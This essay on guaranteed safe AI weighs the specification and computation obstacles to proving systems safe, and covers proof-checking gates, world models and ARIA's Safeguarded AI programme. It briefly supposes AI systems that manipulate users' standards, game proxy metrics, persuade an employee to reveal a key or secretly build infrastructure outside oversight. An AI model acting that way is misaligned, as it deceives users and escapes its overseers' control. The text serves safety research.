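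Suppose that 1% of readers have an ulcer and the developer wants the probability of harm to be at most one in a million. If d = 0.8, only "ask a pharmacist" passes. If d = 1, neither answer passes, because recommending ibuprofen harms the 1% of readers with an ulcer and "ask a pharmacist" harms the other 99%. A third answer, "take ibuprofen unless you have an ulcer", does better, but it still harms readers with undiagnosed ulcers. If they make up one reader in a thousand, the probability of harm is a thousand times the developer's limit. A verifier with unlimited computing power could do this arithmetic instantly, but the developer would still have to decide whether d should be 0.8 or 1.

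The definition does more than restate the word "harm". If a friend would have recommended ibuprofen had the chatbot not done so, the ulcer patient would have bled either way, so by the simple test for causation, the advice did no harm. Halpern's theory of causation allows some facts to stay at their actual values during the comparison, and here we hold fixed that the friend said nothing. Without advice from the chatbot or the friend, the patient takes no tablet, so the chatbot's advice did cause the bleeding. Most people would agree, but it took philosophers and computer scientists a long time to find rules that get such cases right.

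But someone has to supply the inputs. Doctors and statisticians can provide parts of the causal model, such as how often ibuprofen causes bleeding and how many readers have undiagnosed ulcers, but not d, which expresses what a chatbot owes its users. The utilities depend on the reader, who may care more or less about the evening's headache than the developer assumed. Someone also has to decide which alternatives count. If the possible answers include "you have an ulcer, so take paracetamol", then with d = 1 the ulcer patient sent to the pharmacist has been harmed after all, although the chatbot could hardly have known about the ulcer.

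The definition also leaves open how long to wait before recording the outcome. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer in the year 2000. Given what people knew then, that would have looked like good work. If transformers contribute to severe harm decades later, a test based on eventual consequences would classify the invention as misaligned. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. A specification could follow the same principle, but someone would then also have to write a description of what was knowable.

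### Normative, epistemic and dynamic problems

Großmann's division of problems into normative, epistemic and dynamic helps to separate these missing inputs. A normative problem is about what the target should be. An epistemic problem is about finding out what people want and what an action will do. A dynamic problem arises when the target changes over time. In the headache example, choosing d is a normative problem, and finding the number of undiagnosed ulcers is an epistemic one.

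Work that looks purely technical can raise normative problems. Großmann mentions a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues for removing bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. The method removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The distinction is sensible, but no mathematical feature of the numbers separates a stereotype from part of a word's meaning, so the researchers had to judge which was which.

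Asking the public may not settle such questions either. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three policies for drug questions, which are to answer (A), to ask about the reader's health first (Q) and to refuse (R):

- group 1 prefers A to Q to R;
- group 2 prefers Q to R to A;
- group 3 prefers R to A to Q.

Two thirds prefer A to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to A. Whichever policy the developer writes into S, a majority would prefer another. Großmann cites a 2018 paper in which Eckersley uses impossibility theorems from social choice, the field that studies such voting problems, to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand.

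This objection shows only that no rule will please everyone, and a proof doesn't require one that does. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces, instead of one fixed set of human values. Großmann answers that this moves the problem to defining a fair process. For verification, however, only the result of the process has to become a formula. Engineers can program a speed limit into a vehicle without formalising the parliament that set it. But a fair process may well produce a rule like "take reasonable care", which courts can apply but a verifier can't.

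The epistemic problem is harder to get round. Großmann's example is an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a treatment. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. But a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction may exist unnoticed in the wild, or emerge later, and the same work could then help someone make it more dangerous. If W doesn't contain the pathogen, the free verifier will correctly report that the system satisfies S in W, and no amount of computation on W would reveal the omission.

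Behaviour also gives only incomplete evidence of what someone intends or values, as Großmann points out. A user who always skips the warnings on a medicine packet may have read them before, may not care about the risk, or may not realise that it applies to them. These possibilities call for different answers from the chatbot, but it can't tell them apart from this behaviour alone.

Großmann worries that an AI system could itself change the standard it is meant to meet, which he calls performative target shift. For example, a model could satisfy the specification "at least 95% of users find the answers acceptable" by giving better answers, or by gradually getting users to accept worse ones. Großmann's own example is that widespread contact with AI systems may make people more willing to accept AI agency. Standards that simply drifted over time would be a small problem, because the developer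 could update S every year and run the free verifier again.

S could be based on the standards people held before deployment, but then it would also ignore changes of mind made for good reasons. Or S could include a clause that forbids the model to manipulate its users' values. But any informative answer may change what a person thinks, so somebody would have to define which changes count as manipulation, which is again a normative problem.

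### Proofs about symbols

Critics of the guaranteed safe AI programme make a more general argument, which covers machines that act on the physical world as well as systems that only produce text. A proof derives some formulas from others, so it applies to a physical system only as far as the formulas describe that system. The critics argue that for most dangers that matter, nobody can write an accurate enough description.

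They contrast this with how engineers actually use formal verification. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that would guide the landing. The tool covered every permitted input, which simulation could not do. It proved nothing about the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have ruined the mission.

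In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". To meet this standard, a machine that synthesises DNA would have to reject any dangerous sequence. A sequence might be dangerous because it encodes a new virus, or because someone could insert it into human cells. Critics argue that predicting exactly what an unknown virus does to a person would require simulating years of the virus's interaction with the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a minimal genome and about two billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, almost all of them far more complicated.

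The simulation would also need a starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google and their collaborators published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, about a millionth of the whole brain. The data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. The map also shows only the structure of one person's tissue at one moment.

The limited cell simulation is evidence that computation is an obstacle, since a verifier with unlimited computing power could run a simulation of any size. The brain map is evidence that we lack W, which unlimited computing power wouldn't supply. People who cite both to show that specification is the first obstacle are therefore partly arguing for the opposite view.

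*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, treats specification and computation as separate obstacles. His first reason for doubting formal methods is that nobody can usefully reason about the weights of even a small language model. His second is that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. For example, he thinks biologists know too little about DNA for a proof of safety. Only the second reason would still apply if verification took no computation.

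Misinformation may be harder still. A developer can't know who will read a chatbot's answer, which might appear in a political speech or be emailed to a stranger, so it's unclear whose mind W would have to describe. The property is also hard to define, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it as a picture of a different event. Proving that every sentence is true therefore wouldn't prove that the answers misinform nobody.

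### Physics as the world model

One bold reply to the claim that no accurate W exists is that physicists already have one. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories of physics are probably completely accurate within certain domains. The known gaps, such as quantum gravity, appear irrelevant to present AI systems. A specification verified relative to those theories should then hold in reality, provided it also requires the system to stay within the domains where they are accurate.

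Defenders of this view, including Omohundro, point out that experiments have confirmed the standard theory of particles at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10. Nothing that a chatbot, a drone or a virus does involves energies close to the tested limit.

Sceptics reply that nobody can calculate everyday events from these equations. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out in practice which kinds of ice form under high pressure. Engineers use separate approximations for fluids, semiconductors and friction, and choose them partly from large-scale measurements. On this view, the agreement between fundamental physics and ordinary life is largely untested. Defenders of the theory answer that physicists know what each approximation leaves out. For instance, physicists can show, without simulating it,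 that the gravity between two water molecules is far too weak to affect the freezing point. This answer is probably right, but it supports the theory without showing that anyone can use it to calculate everyday events.

Another objection is that even a calculable world may be unpredictable. The reply is that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, which obeys $m\ddot{x} = -kx$. Its energy is

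$$E = \tfrac12 m\dot{x}^2 + \tfrac12 kx^2,$$

and the rate of change of E is $\dot{x}(m\ddot{x} + kx) = 0$. The energy therefore never changes, and since neither term can be negative, $|x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$ forever. Two lines of algebra cover an infinite future. Whether anything similar exists for a brain or a large neural network is another question, and the sceptics doubt it.

If the verifier had unlimited computing power, most of this dispute would disappear, because it could work directly with the fundamental equations. Two gaps would remain. One, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, is that whether a molecule is toxic depends on initial conditions, such as the state of human cells, that nobody can deduce from physics. They propose to infer these conditions from data, with conservative allowances for uncertainty. In a chaotic system, such allowances grow quickly. If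 an error doubles every day, an uncertainty of one part in a billion grows to cover the whole range of possibilities in 30 days.

The other gap is in S. The equations of physics have terms for fields and particles but none for injuries, so someone would still have to define which arrangements of particles count as an injured person. The laws of physics provide no basis for choosing d.

### The distant database

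In a more technical example from the same debate, a developer wants to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server (MySQL 5.1.32, say) somewhere on the internet. Each request the program sends may be ordinary, and only a particular sequence causes the failure.

Claims about the program itself are much easier. A developer can state, and sometimes prove, that the program never writes outside its allotted memory or runs two motors in opposite directions at once. By contrast, the claim about the database requires W to contain the server's code, and the general claim that the program breaks nothing online requires the code of every system it might reach. The general claim also requires a definition of "bug" for each system, which means knowing what that system's designers intended.

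The developer could forbid all network traffic, which is easy to state but makes many programs useless. A better option is to prove instead that the server behaves correctly whatever requests arrive. That theorem concerns one known program, and it protects the server against every AI system, including those that nobody has built yet. Omohundro favours using formal methods in this way to secure software, hardware and cryptography against attack. This would take an enormous amount of work, but people could write the statements to be proved. The approach doesn't extend to property (c), because nobody can redesign readers so that no advice harms them.

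### Impossible, or not yet done?

Defenders of formal methods complain that the critics attack a broader claim than the one on offer. "This machine makes no harmful DNA" may be impossible to state, but "this machine makes none of the pathogens on this list" is not. Let L be the list and N(L) the set of all sequences that resemble a listed one closely enough, by some fixed measure. For every order q, the requirement is

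$$\mathrm{output}(q) \notin N(L).$$

The proof would not need a model of the human body. Biologists would use their knowledge to draw up the list and define the measure of resemblance, which is a matter of validation.

The complaint is partly fair, because the critics' demand for a simulated human body doesn't apply to this formula. But Tegmark and Omohundro promised "provably safe for humans," which covers much more than a list does. The list also gives no protection against a new virus, which is the danger that advanced AI is most likely to add.

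The argument about two readers comes closest to a proof of impossibility. It shows that no rule based on the text alone can separate harmful from harmless advice, but it doesn't apply to a specification that also refers to a world model. The voting example rules out a policy that no majority would want to replace, but it doesn't rule out a definition of harm.

Vagueness doesn't make specification impossible either. When people disagree about borderline cases of harm, a developer can collect several reasonable definitions and require the system to be safe under all of them. This rules out some harmless borderline answers. As the headache example showed, it may also rule out every answer if one definition uses d = 1.

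The history of bridge building gives some reason for optimism. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers developed design rules, learned where they applied, and revised them after failures, without ever defining everything that could go wrong with a bridge. A proof assistant could now check a design against such rules. But a bridge that satisfies them is very likely, not certain, to stand, and engineers could learn from collapses because each one did limited damage and everybody agreed on what counted as a collapse.

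In one sense, a definition of harmful advice must exist. Experienced doctors judge advice fairly well when they know the patient, so some physical process in their brains computes an approximation to "harmful". A complete description of that process would be a formula, but it would be far too long for anyone to read, and people could check it against what they mean by "harmful" only by trying it on examples. A proof needs a specification that people can examine and endorse. Nobody has produced such a definition of harm for a general-purpose assistant or shown that one is impossible.

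## The guaranteed safe AI case that both obstacles can be managed

Dalrymple and colleagues don't think progress has to wait for such a definition. The 17 authors, who include Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia and Steve Omohundro, concede that harm is hard to define and that proofs take a lot of resources even for fairly simple programs. But they argue that developers can keep both problems manageable by using the freedom they often have to choose what they build and what they try to prove about it. They also argue that partial successes would be worth having even if the most ambitious plans fail.

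### Levels of assurance

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades options for the world model, specification and verifier by how much safety each would give if it worked, regardless of how hard it is to achieve.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
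| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formula with learned parts for some human concepts | Fuzzing that sees only inputs and outputs |
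| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas that an AI assembles from parts that humans have audited | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, plus a bound on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
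| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Level 8 may not be very useful for a language model. A verifier that has tried 10¹⁸ of the 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts can calculate its coverage exactly, but that coverage is only one part in 10²⁹. Level 10 isn't necessary if a small program can check the proof.

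Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI sets requirements for both the specification and the world model. The specification has to describe acceptable effects mathematically, so specification levels 0 to 2 appear to fall short. The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and people should ideally be able to understand it. This excludes world model level 0 and makes a black-box simulator hard to defend. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

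A high level doesn't imply an important guarantee. Property (a), local robustness, doesn't depend on the outside world, so its world model is at level 5, but its specification is only at level 3. For property (c), a formula that relies on a trained model to interpret "harmful" would be at level 4. Level 7 would cover (c) completely, but reaching it would require solving the specification problem.

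### Checking outputs instead of weights

The most important way to address the computation problem is to prove things about an AI system's output rather than the system itself. An untrusted model generates a plan or program, along with a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted checker then verifies the proof, and the plan or program is used only if the proof passes.

Suppose that a large neural network recommends insulin doses, and that blood glucose must be within the earlier limits of 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre once the dose has worked. According to the world model (the numbers are invented), each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 1.5 to 2.5, and a reading of 12 means that the true value is between 11.5 and 12.5. The network proposes two units and submits this proof:

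$$11.5 - 2 \times 2.5 = 6.5 \ge 3.9, \qquad 12.5 - 2 \times 1.5 = 9.5 \le 10.$$

The checker repeats the arithmetic and accepts the proof. If the network proposes four units, glucose could fall to 11.5 − 10 = 1.5. No valid proof exists for that dose, so the checker rejects whatever the network submits.

In general, let y be the proposed output, π the proof, and y₀ a fallback that people have already shown to be safe, such as calling a nurse. A gate between the network and the world releases

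$$G(y,\pi) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the checker accepts } \pi \text{ as a proof that } y \text{ satisfies } S \text{ in } W, \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the checker accepts, then y satisfies S in W, because the checker is sound. If it rejects, the gate releases y₀, which also satisfies S. So everything that leaves the gate satisfies S in W, for every input and every possible network. This argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it would hold even if the network had a trillion parameters or optimized its outputs to hurt the patient. The filter for property (b) is a special case in which the checker needs no proof, because it can test directly whether the output contains a forbidden string.

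Verifying the network would require covering every prompt in advance, whereas the gate checks one output at a time. This avoids the coNP-completeness results for networks, but a similar difficulty returns if the output is itself a program that must be safe on every input. Some safe programs have no short proof of their safety, but the network can search for a program that does the job and has one. The gate can reject all other programs, including some safe ones, so it is sound but incomplete. Omohundro responds similarly to arguments from the halting problem, saying that designers can write software with verification in mind.

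Someone or something still has to find the proofs, which for ordinary software has required a great deal of expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI system to find them, using only mathematics and computer science as training material, and letting it act only by adding statements to a library of proven facts. It would know little about the outside world, which they expect to limit its potential for seeking power. It could still work on the insulin problem, because it would receive W and S as formulas.

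The gate's safety depends heavily on S and W, however. The network may choose any output that passes, so S has to be strict enough that even the worst such output is acceptable. In the example, every dose from about 1.7 to 3.0 units passes, and a hostile network could pick whichever is worst for the patient. S also omits potassium, which insulin lowers too. W can also be wrong. If the patient has just exercised and each unit now lowers glucose by 5, two units take it from 12 to 2, even though the proof was valid.

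A fallback may be hard to find as well, because stopping isn't always safe. A car can't simply switch off its controller on a motorway. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a design that deals with this. The network proposes one action at a time, and a simple backup controller stands by. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can very likely bring the car to safety. The car starts in R, and before each action the checker must establish that the car will still be in R afterwards. If it succeeds, the car takes the action. If it fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. By induction, the car is still in R at that point, so the backup can very likely bring it to safety. The backup needs its own proof, but it can be a far simpler program than the network because it doesn't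 have to drive well.

### Networks that are built to be checked

Some controllers have to act too quickly for a checker to examine each action, so the network itself needs a proof. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA included this case. His programme would adapt a powerful model into a network that a verifier could handle, for example by pruning the model or training a smaller one to imitate it.

One kind of certificate for such a network is a function V that gives every state a number. V has to be low wherever the system may start and high in every unsafe state, and it must never increase while the system runs. The system then can't reach an unsafe state. (The energy of the mass on a spring plays this part in the physics example.) If N is the network and f(x, u) is the state that follows when the controller takes action u in state x, the last condition is

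$$\forall x:\ V\big(f(x, N(x))\big) \le V(x).$$

An AI system can search for V, and checking a candidate usually takes much less computation than finding one. But the condition contains N, so the check depends on N's weights. For a ReLU controller, the check resembles the reachability question, which is hard in the worst case. The plan is to train N so that the worst case doesn't arise. If the verifier finds a state that breaks the specification, the developer adds it to the training data and tries again.

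This may work for controllers of modest size, but it doesn't help with an already-trained frontier language model. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested in 2023 that developers could replace neural networks, or important modules of them, with ordinary code that a verifier can check. An AI system might write the code from scratch, or automated tools might extract it from what a network has learned. No one knows whether ordinary code can reproduce most of what makes a large language model useful.

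Dalrymple and colleagues give another argument for checking a system from outside. The rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, so someone who wants to rule out illegal moves should write down the rules rather than analyze the program. They expect the same to hold in many other areas, although they call this an empirical question.

### Moves against the specification problem

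If the proof only has to cover outputs, most of the remaining difficulty is stating what the outputs must satisfy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow properties that need no theory of harm. Examples are that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that an AI chip works only in a permitted place, stops after a fixed time or shuts down on a remote command.

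Tegmark and Omohundro want to combine such parts into larger structures, which they call provably compliant systems. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware, so they start with sensors, memory devices and processors that come with proofs based on physics. A sensor's specification might require it to detect tampering and erase its secret keys. The proof for a larger system then uses the proofs of its components as premises. This would partly answer the complaint that proofs are only about symbols, if the physical models of the components are accurate. But a theorem about an off switch establishes only that the chip stops when the signal arrives, and someone still has to notice the danger and send the signal.

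Developers can also prove a conservative condition S′ that is stricter than the property S they care about. For instance, S′ might require that an AI system has no incentive to influence anything outside its task. This is safer than using a proxy for S. The number of complaints, for example, may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a system optimises for few complaints. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If S′ implies S, any system that satisfies S′ also satisfies S, however strongly it optimises. But proving this implication formally requires a formula for S, which developers lack, so people have to judge it informally. They can do that with confidence for "never output anything", but the judgement gets harder as S′ allows more useful behaviour.

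The guaranteed safe AI approach also requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. An ordinary reward function may have no upper limit, so a system can always look for ways to score higher. Once it meets a requirement like "the probability of an accident is below one in a million", it has nothing further to gain. This helps, but a system that also pursues some task will still tend to find harmful options that help with the task and that the specification permits.

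Another suggestion is Seshia's advice to specify the whole car instead of its pedestrian detector. Such a requirement can also be turned into a demand on the detector. Suppose that a car travels at 20 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs

$$20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 35 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. To stop two metres short of an obstacle, it must detect the obstacle at 37 metres. Engineers still have to measure how often the detector misses something at that distance and put the error rate into W. Dalrymple and colleagues would add monitors that check on the road whether the assumptions in W still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a backup with a smaller set of core safety rules and weaker assumptions.

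AI systems could help to write specifications, criticise them and find cases where two specifications give different results. In the headache example, an AI system could point out that the healthy reader counts as harmed only under the definition with d = 1, but the developer would still have to choose d.

Developers could also learn the specification from data about what people prefer. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that even unlimited data often fit several different reward functions, and that people usually can't interpret the learned function. In one variant, a person and an AI system play a cooperative game and share a reward that only the person knows, so the system has to keep learning from the person. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many of the same problems apply to this variant.

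Most of these moves replace the original property with another one. This is reasonable for an insulin pump or a car, but it may not prevent a general assistant from giving harmful advice.

### Does every approach need a world model?

Critics say that the world is too complicated for any world model W to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this objection applies to every approach to AI safety, because every approach relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a world model good enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

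They are right that every approach makes assumptions. For example, the road tests mentioned earlier assume that traffic won't change, and the company that runs them may never write that assumption down. A regulator can dispute an explicit assumption much more easily than a hidden one.

But some methods need far less knowledge of how the world works. In a drug trial, researchers might give a drug to a random half of 10,000 volunteers and count the side effects. They must assume that future patients will resemble the volunteers, but they don't need a model of the liver, which a proof that the drug is safe would require. The trial can miss rare or delayed effects, so strictly speaking it doesn't "ensure" safety. But if only a proof counts as ensuring something, the paper's conclusion is true almost by definition, and it gives no reason to prefer proofs where good models are missing.

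They also argue that the most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require sufficiently accurate world models to exist. This argument has some merit, but a safety proof has to exclude every route to harm, which demands more of a world model than finding one plan that works. An AI system's knowledge of the world may also be spread across its weights in a form that no auditor can read. The authors themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

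Their remedy is to include a whole set of possible behaviours for each person in W, and to require the system to be safe under all of them. In the insulin example, suppose that the patient may or may not eat a snack that raises glucose by 3. A dose of u units must then satisfy

$$11.5 - 2.5u \ge 3.9 \quad \text{and} \quad 15.5 - 1.5u \le 10.$$

The first condition requires u to be at most 3.04 and the second requires it to be at least 3.67, so no dose satisfies both and the gate always calls the nurse. Allowing for more behaviours made W more trustworthy but left the system unable to do anything useful. One remedy, which Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend, is to make guarantees for shorter periods. The system could give a small dose, measure again after an hour and see whether the patient has eaten. A chatbot often has no comparable way to find out how its advice affected a reader.

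### Omohundro's narrower aim

In 2024, a commenter in an online discussion asked Omohundro whether he was claiming that one could formally prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. The commenter saw enormous problems both in defining which arrangements of atoms count as "safe" and in predicting what a complex set of neural networks will do.

Omohundro didn't offer a solution to either problem. He answered that he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which covers the software, hardware and cryptography mentioned earlier. Designers would model these systems in a tool like Lean and prove that no adversary in a specified class can break specified safety criteria. If 𝒜 is the class of adversaries and M a device that holds a secret key, a typical theorem might be

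$$\forall A \in \mathcal{A}:\ A \text{ does not obtain the key from } M.$$

M is now the infrastructure, and the AI system is one of the attackers. As with the database server, nobody has to inspect the AI's weights or define harm.

This avoids both of the commenter's problems, but it proves nothing about how the AI system behaves. The theorem would still hold if an AI system talked an employee into revealing the key. The guarantee also depends on whether 𝒜 includes everything that real attackers can do. Omohundro's list also included social mechanisms that resist manipulation. Those would require someone to define manipulation, which is again a specification problem.

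The commenter welcomed the clarification and called the narrower aim a potentially useful supplement to alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right goals. But the commenter added that an unaligned system could act outside the protected infrastructure, for example by secretly building its own. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge issue. His long-term designs require all AI systems to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the risk to be highest before that happens. Full protection would therefore depend on nearly everyone adopting the infrastructure, which is mostly a political problem.

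He still supported checking what AI systems produce. In the same exchange, he described untrusted systems that submit control actions, code or hardware designs with proofs attached as a "hugely important pattern". He set aside only the much larger claim that someone could prove a powerful neural network itself safe.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's programme was meant to show that the broader approach works. Dalrymple, its first director, published his plan in early 2024. It centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would keep an autonomous system within agreed limits and provide checkable proofs that it was doing so.

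Dalrymple organised the work around three claims he wanted to refute. A project on tools would challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. A machine-learning project would challenge the claim that training AI systems to provably meet such a specification could not be economically competitive. Industrial applications would then counter the claim that nobody would use these systems. If everything worked, he hoped for an international agreement to use frontier AI only with quantitative safety guarantees, until society was well enough defended against rogue AI.

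Dalrymple gave an example of a specification. In simplified notation, with H₁(v) for "person v comes to harm when the AI controller runs" and H₀(v) for "v comes to harm when the AI does nothing", it reads

$$\Pr\big(\exists v:\ H_1(v) \land \lnot H_0(v)\big) < 10^{-4}.$$

The controller should almost never harm somebody who would otherwise have been fine. The formula is only an illustration and does not define harm. Even a reasonable formula like this can easily go wrong. Suppose the controller balances an electricity grid and, if it did nothing, a blackout would harm everyone. Then H₀(v) is true for every person, the condition in brackets is never met, and the specification allows the controller to do anything. A developer would have to replace "does nothing" with a better default, such as the existing control system.

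Dalrymple wanted the programme's applications to come from areas that scientists already understand and can measure, and whose behaviour doesn't depend too sensitively on initial conditions. The main difficulty should be the large number of components or, less preferably, inefficient calculations. Electricity grids and supply chains are possible examples. These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they exclude the cases in which nobody knows how to write W. Success would therefore have been good evidence that proofs can scale to large engineered systems, but much weaker evidence that they can rule out harmful advice.

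In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning project before choosing a team for its main phase. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA decided to expand the tools instead, so that general-purpose AI systems could use them to produce proofs.

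ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical processes and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, again cites the pace of AI progress, which it says disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available.

Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, has since taken over as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second programme thesis, from May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million once set aside for machine learning went to the tools. She also gives a non-technical reason for the programme's new aim of making society more resilient, which is that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

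None of these documents says that specification or computation proved too hard, and ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged, so the change shouldn't count as evidence for either side of the debate. But ARIA cancelled the project meant to test whether a learned controller with proven safety bounds could outperform ordinary ones, so the programme is now less likely to produce such evidence.

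The present programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. She expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme studies how people can audit these.

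ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, explains why the field suits formal methods. If an attacker can only send bits through a wire, engineers can in principle describe everything the attacker might do. To keep the problem this well defined, the call leaves out attacks that rely on misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers, physical signals such as a chip's power use, or deceiving people. ARIA cites an estimate that attacks that work purely through code account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

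Even within these limits, ARIA describes difficulties with computation and labour as well as with specification. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system. The behaviour of a processor's instructions is often specified only in prose documents that run to hundreds of pages, and people discover the ambiguities when two manufacturers' chips behave differently. ARIA also warns that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use, so it planned to pay an independent team to attack the verified systems for one week in every eight.

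## The case that the two obstacles cannot be ranked

Some researchers doubt that anyone can rank the two obstacles. One version of this view is that either obstacle would block a proof of safety even if the other disappeared. Another is that shrinking one usually enlarges the other, so their sizes depend on the property the developer chooses. In predicting that trust will depend more and more on specifications, Ammann assumes instead that proofs can get easier while specifications stay hard.

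The imaginary aids make the first version more precise. If a developer has neither a correct formula nor a feasible way to check it, neither the free verifier nor the free specifier is enough on its own, so neither obstacle is binding.

### Objections on both sides

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing whether programs satisfy stated properties, comes close to this position. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he describes a chain from the properties people want to a specification, then to an implementation, and finally to reality, and he sees a substantial gap at every link. He doubts that anyone can reason about billions of weights. He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather list specific threats and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

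These objections are independent, but they don't apply equally to every design. Only the objection to the world model applies to the gate that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Hatfield-Dodds presents both objections as an engineer's personal judgement and supports formal verification as one method among several.

Großmann's argument is a series of "even if" steps. Even if people agreed on a target, he argues, nobody could generally certify that a system meets it in open-ended use. Even if a single system did meet it, groups of such systems might still cause harm, so success at one level doesn't carry over to the next.

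To illustrate the last step, suppose that two AI agents share an account containing £100, and that each has been proved never to spend more than £60. Together they can still overdraw the account by £20. The proofs are correct, but the specifications for the individual agents don't imply the one people want for the pair. A developer could write a joint specification, but the verifier would then have to consider both agents at once. If each has 1,000 possible states, the pair has a million, and ten such agents have 10³⁰. Moving up a level can therefore bring back both obstacles.

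Großmann's empirical evidence is less conclusive. He cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites on this point established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

### What the hardness theorems assume

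Großmann relies partly on complexity theory to argue that certification is generally infeasible. He cites a 2025 preprint's result that checking a sufficiently expressive policy against a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula φ with true-or-false variables and builds a policy that outputs "safe" when φ is true and "unsafe" when it is false. The policy is always safe exactly when φ is true for every assignment, and deciding whether a formula is true for every assignment is a standard coNP-complete problem.

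This reasoning is valid, but the construction supplies the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so it measures how hard it is to check a property that someone has already stated.

The preprint also says that its result holds when a small error rate is allowed, but its theorem covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. There are 2ᵐ possible inputs, so a single failure exceeds any such tolerance, and the requirement is still zero failures. With 40 variables, the limit is about 10⁻¹². The theorem therefore doesn't cover a requirement of at most one failure in a billion, although the preprint treats that requirement as intractable.

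The preprint also claims that safe policies have measure zero, which means that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. It extends this claim to policies with any small tolerance for error. Yet in its own experiment with 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make any safe policy unsafe, but a policy with some margin of safety would remain safe after a small enough change.

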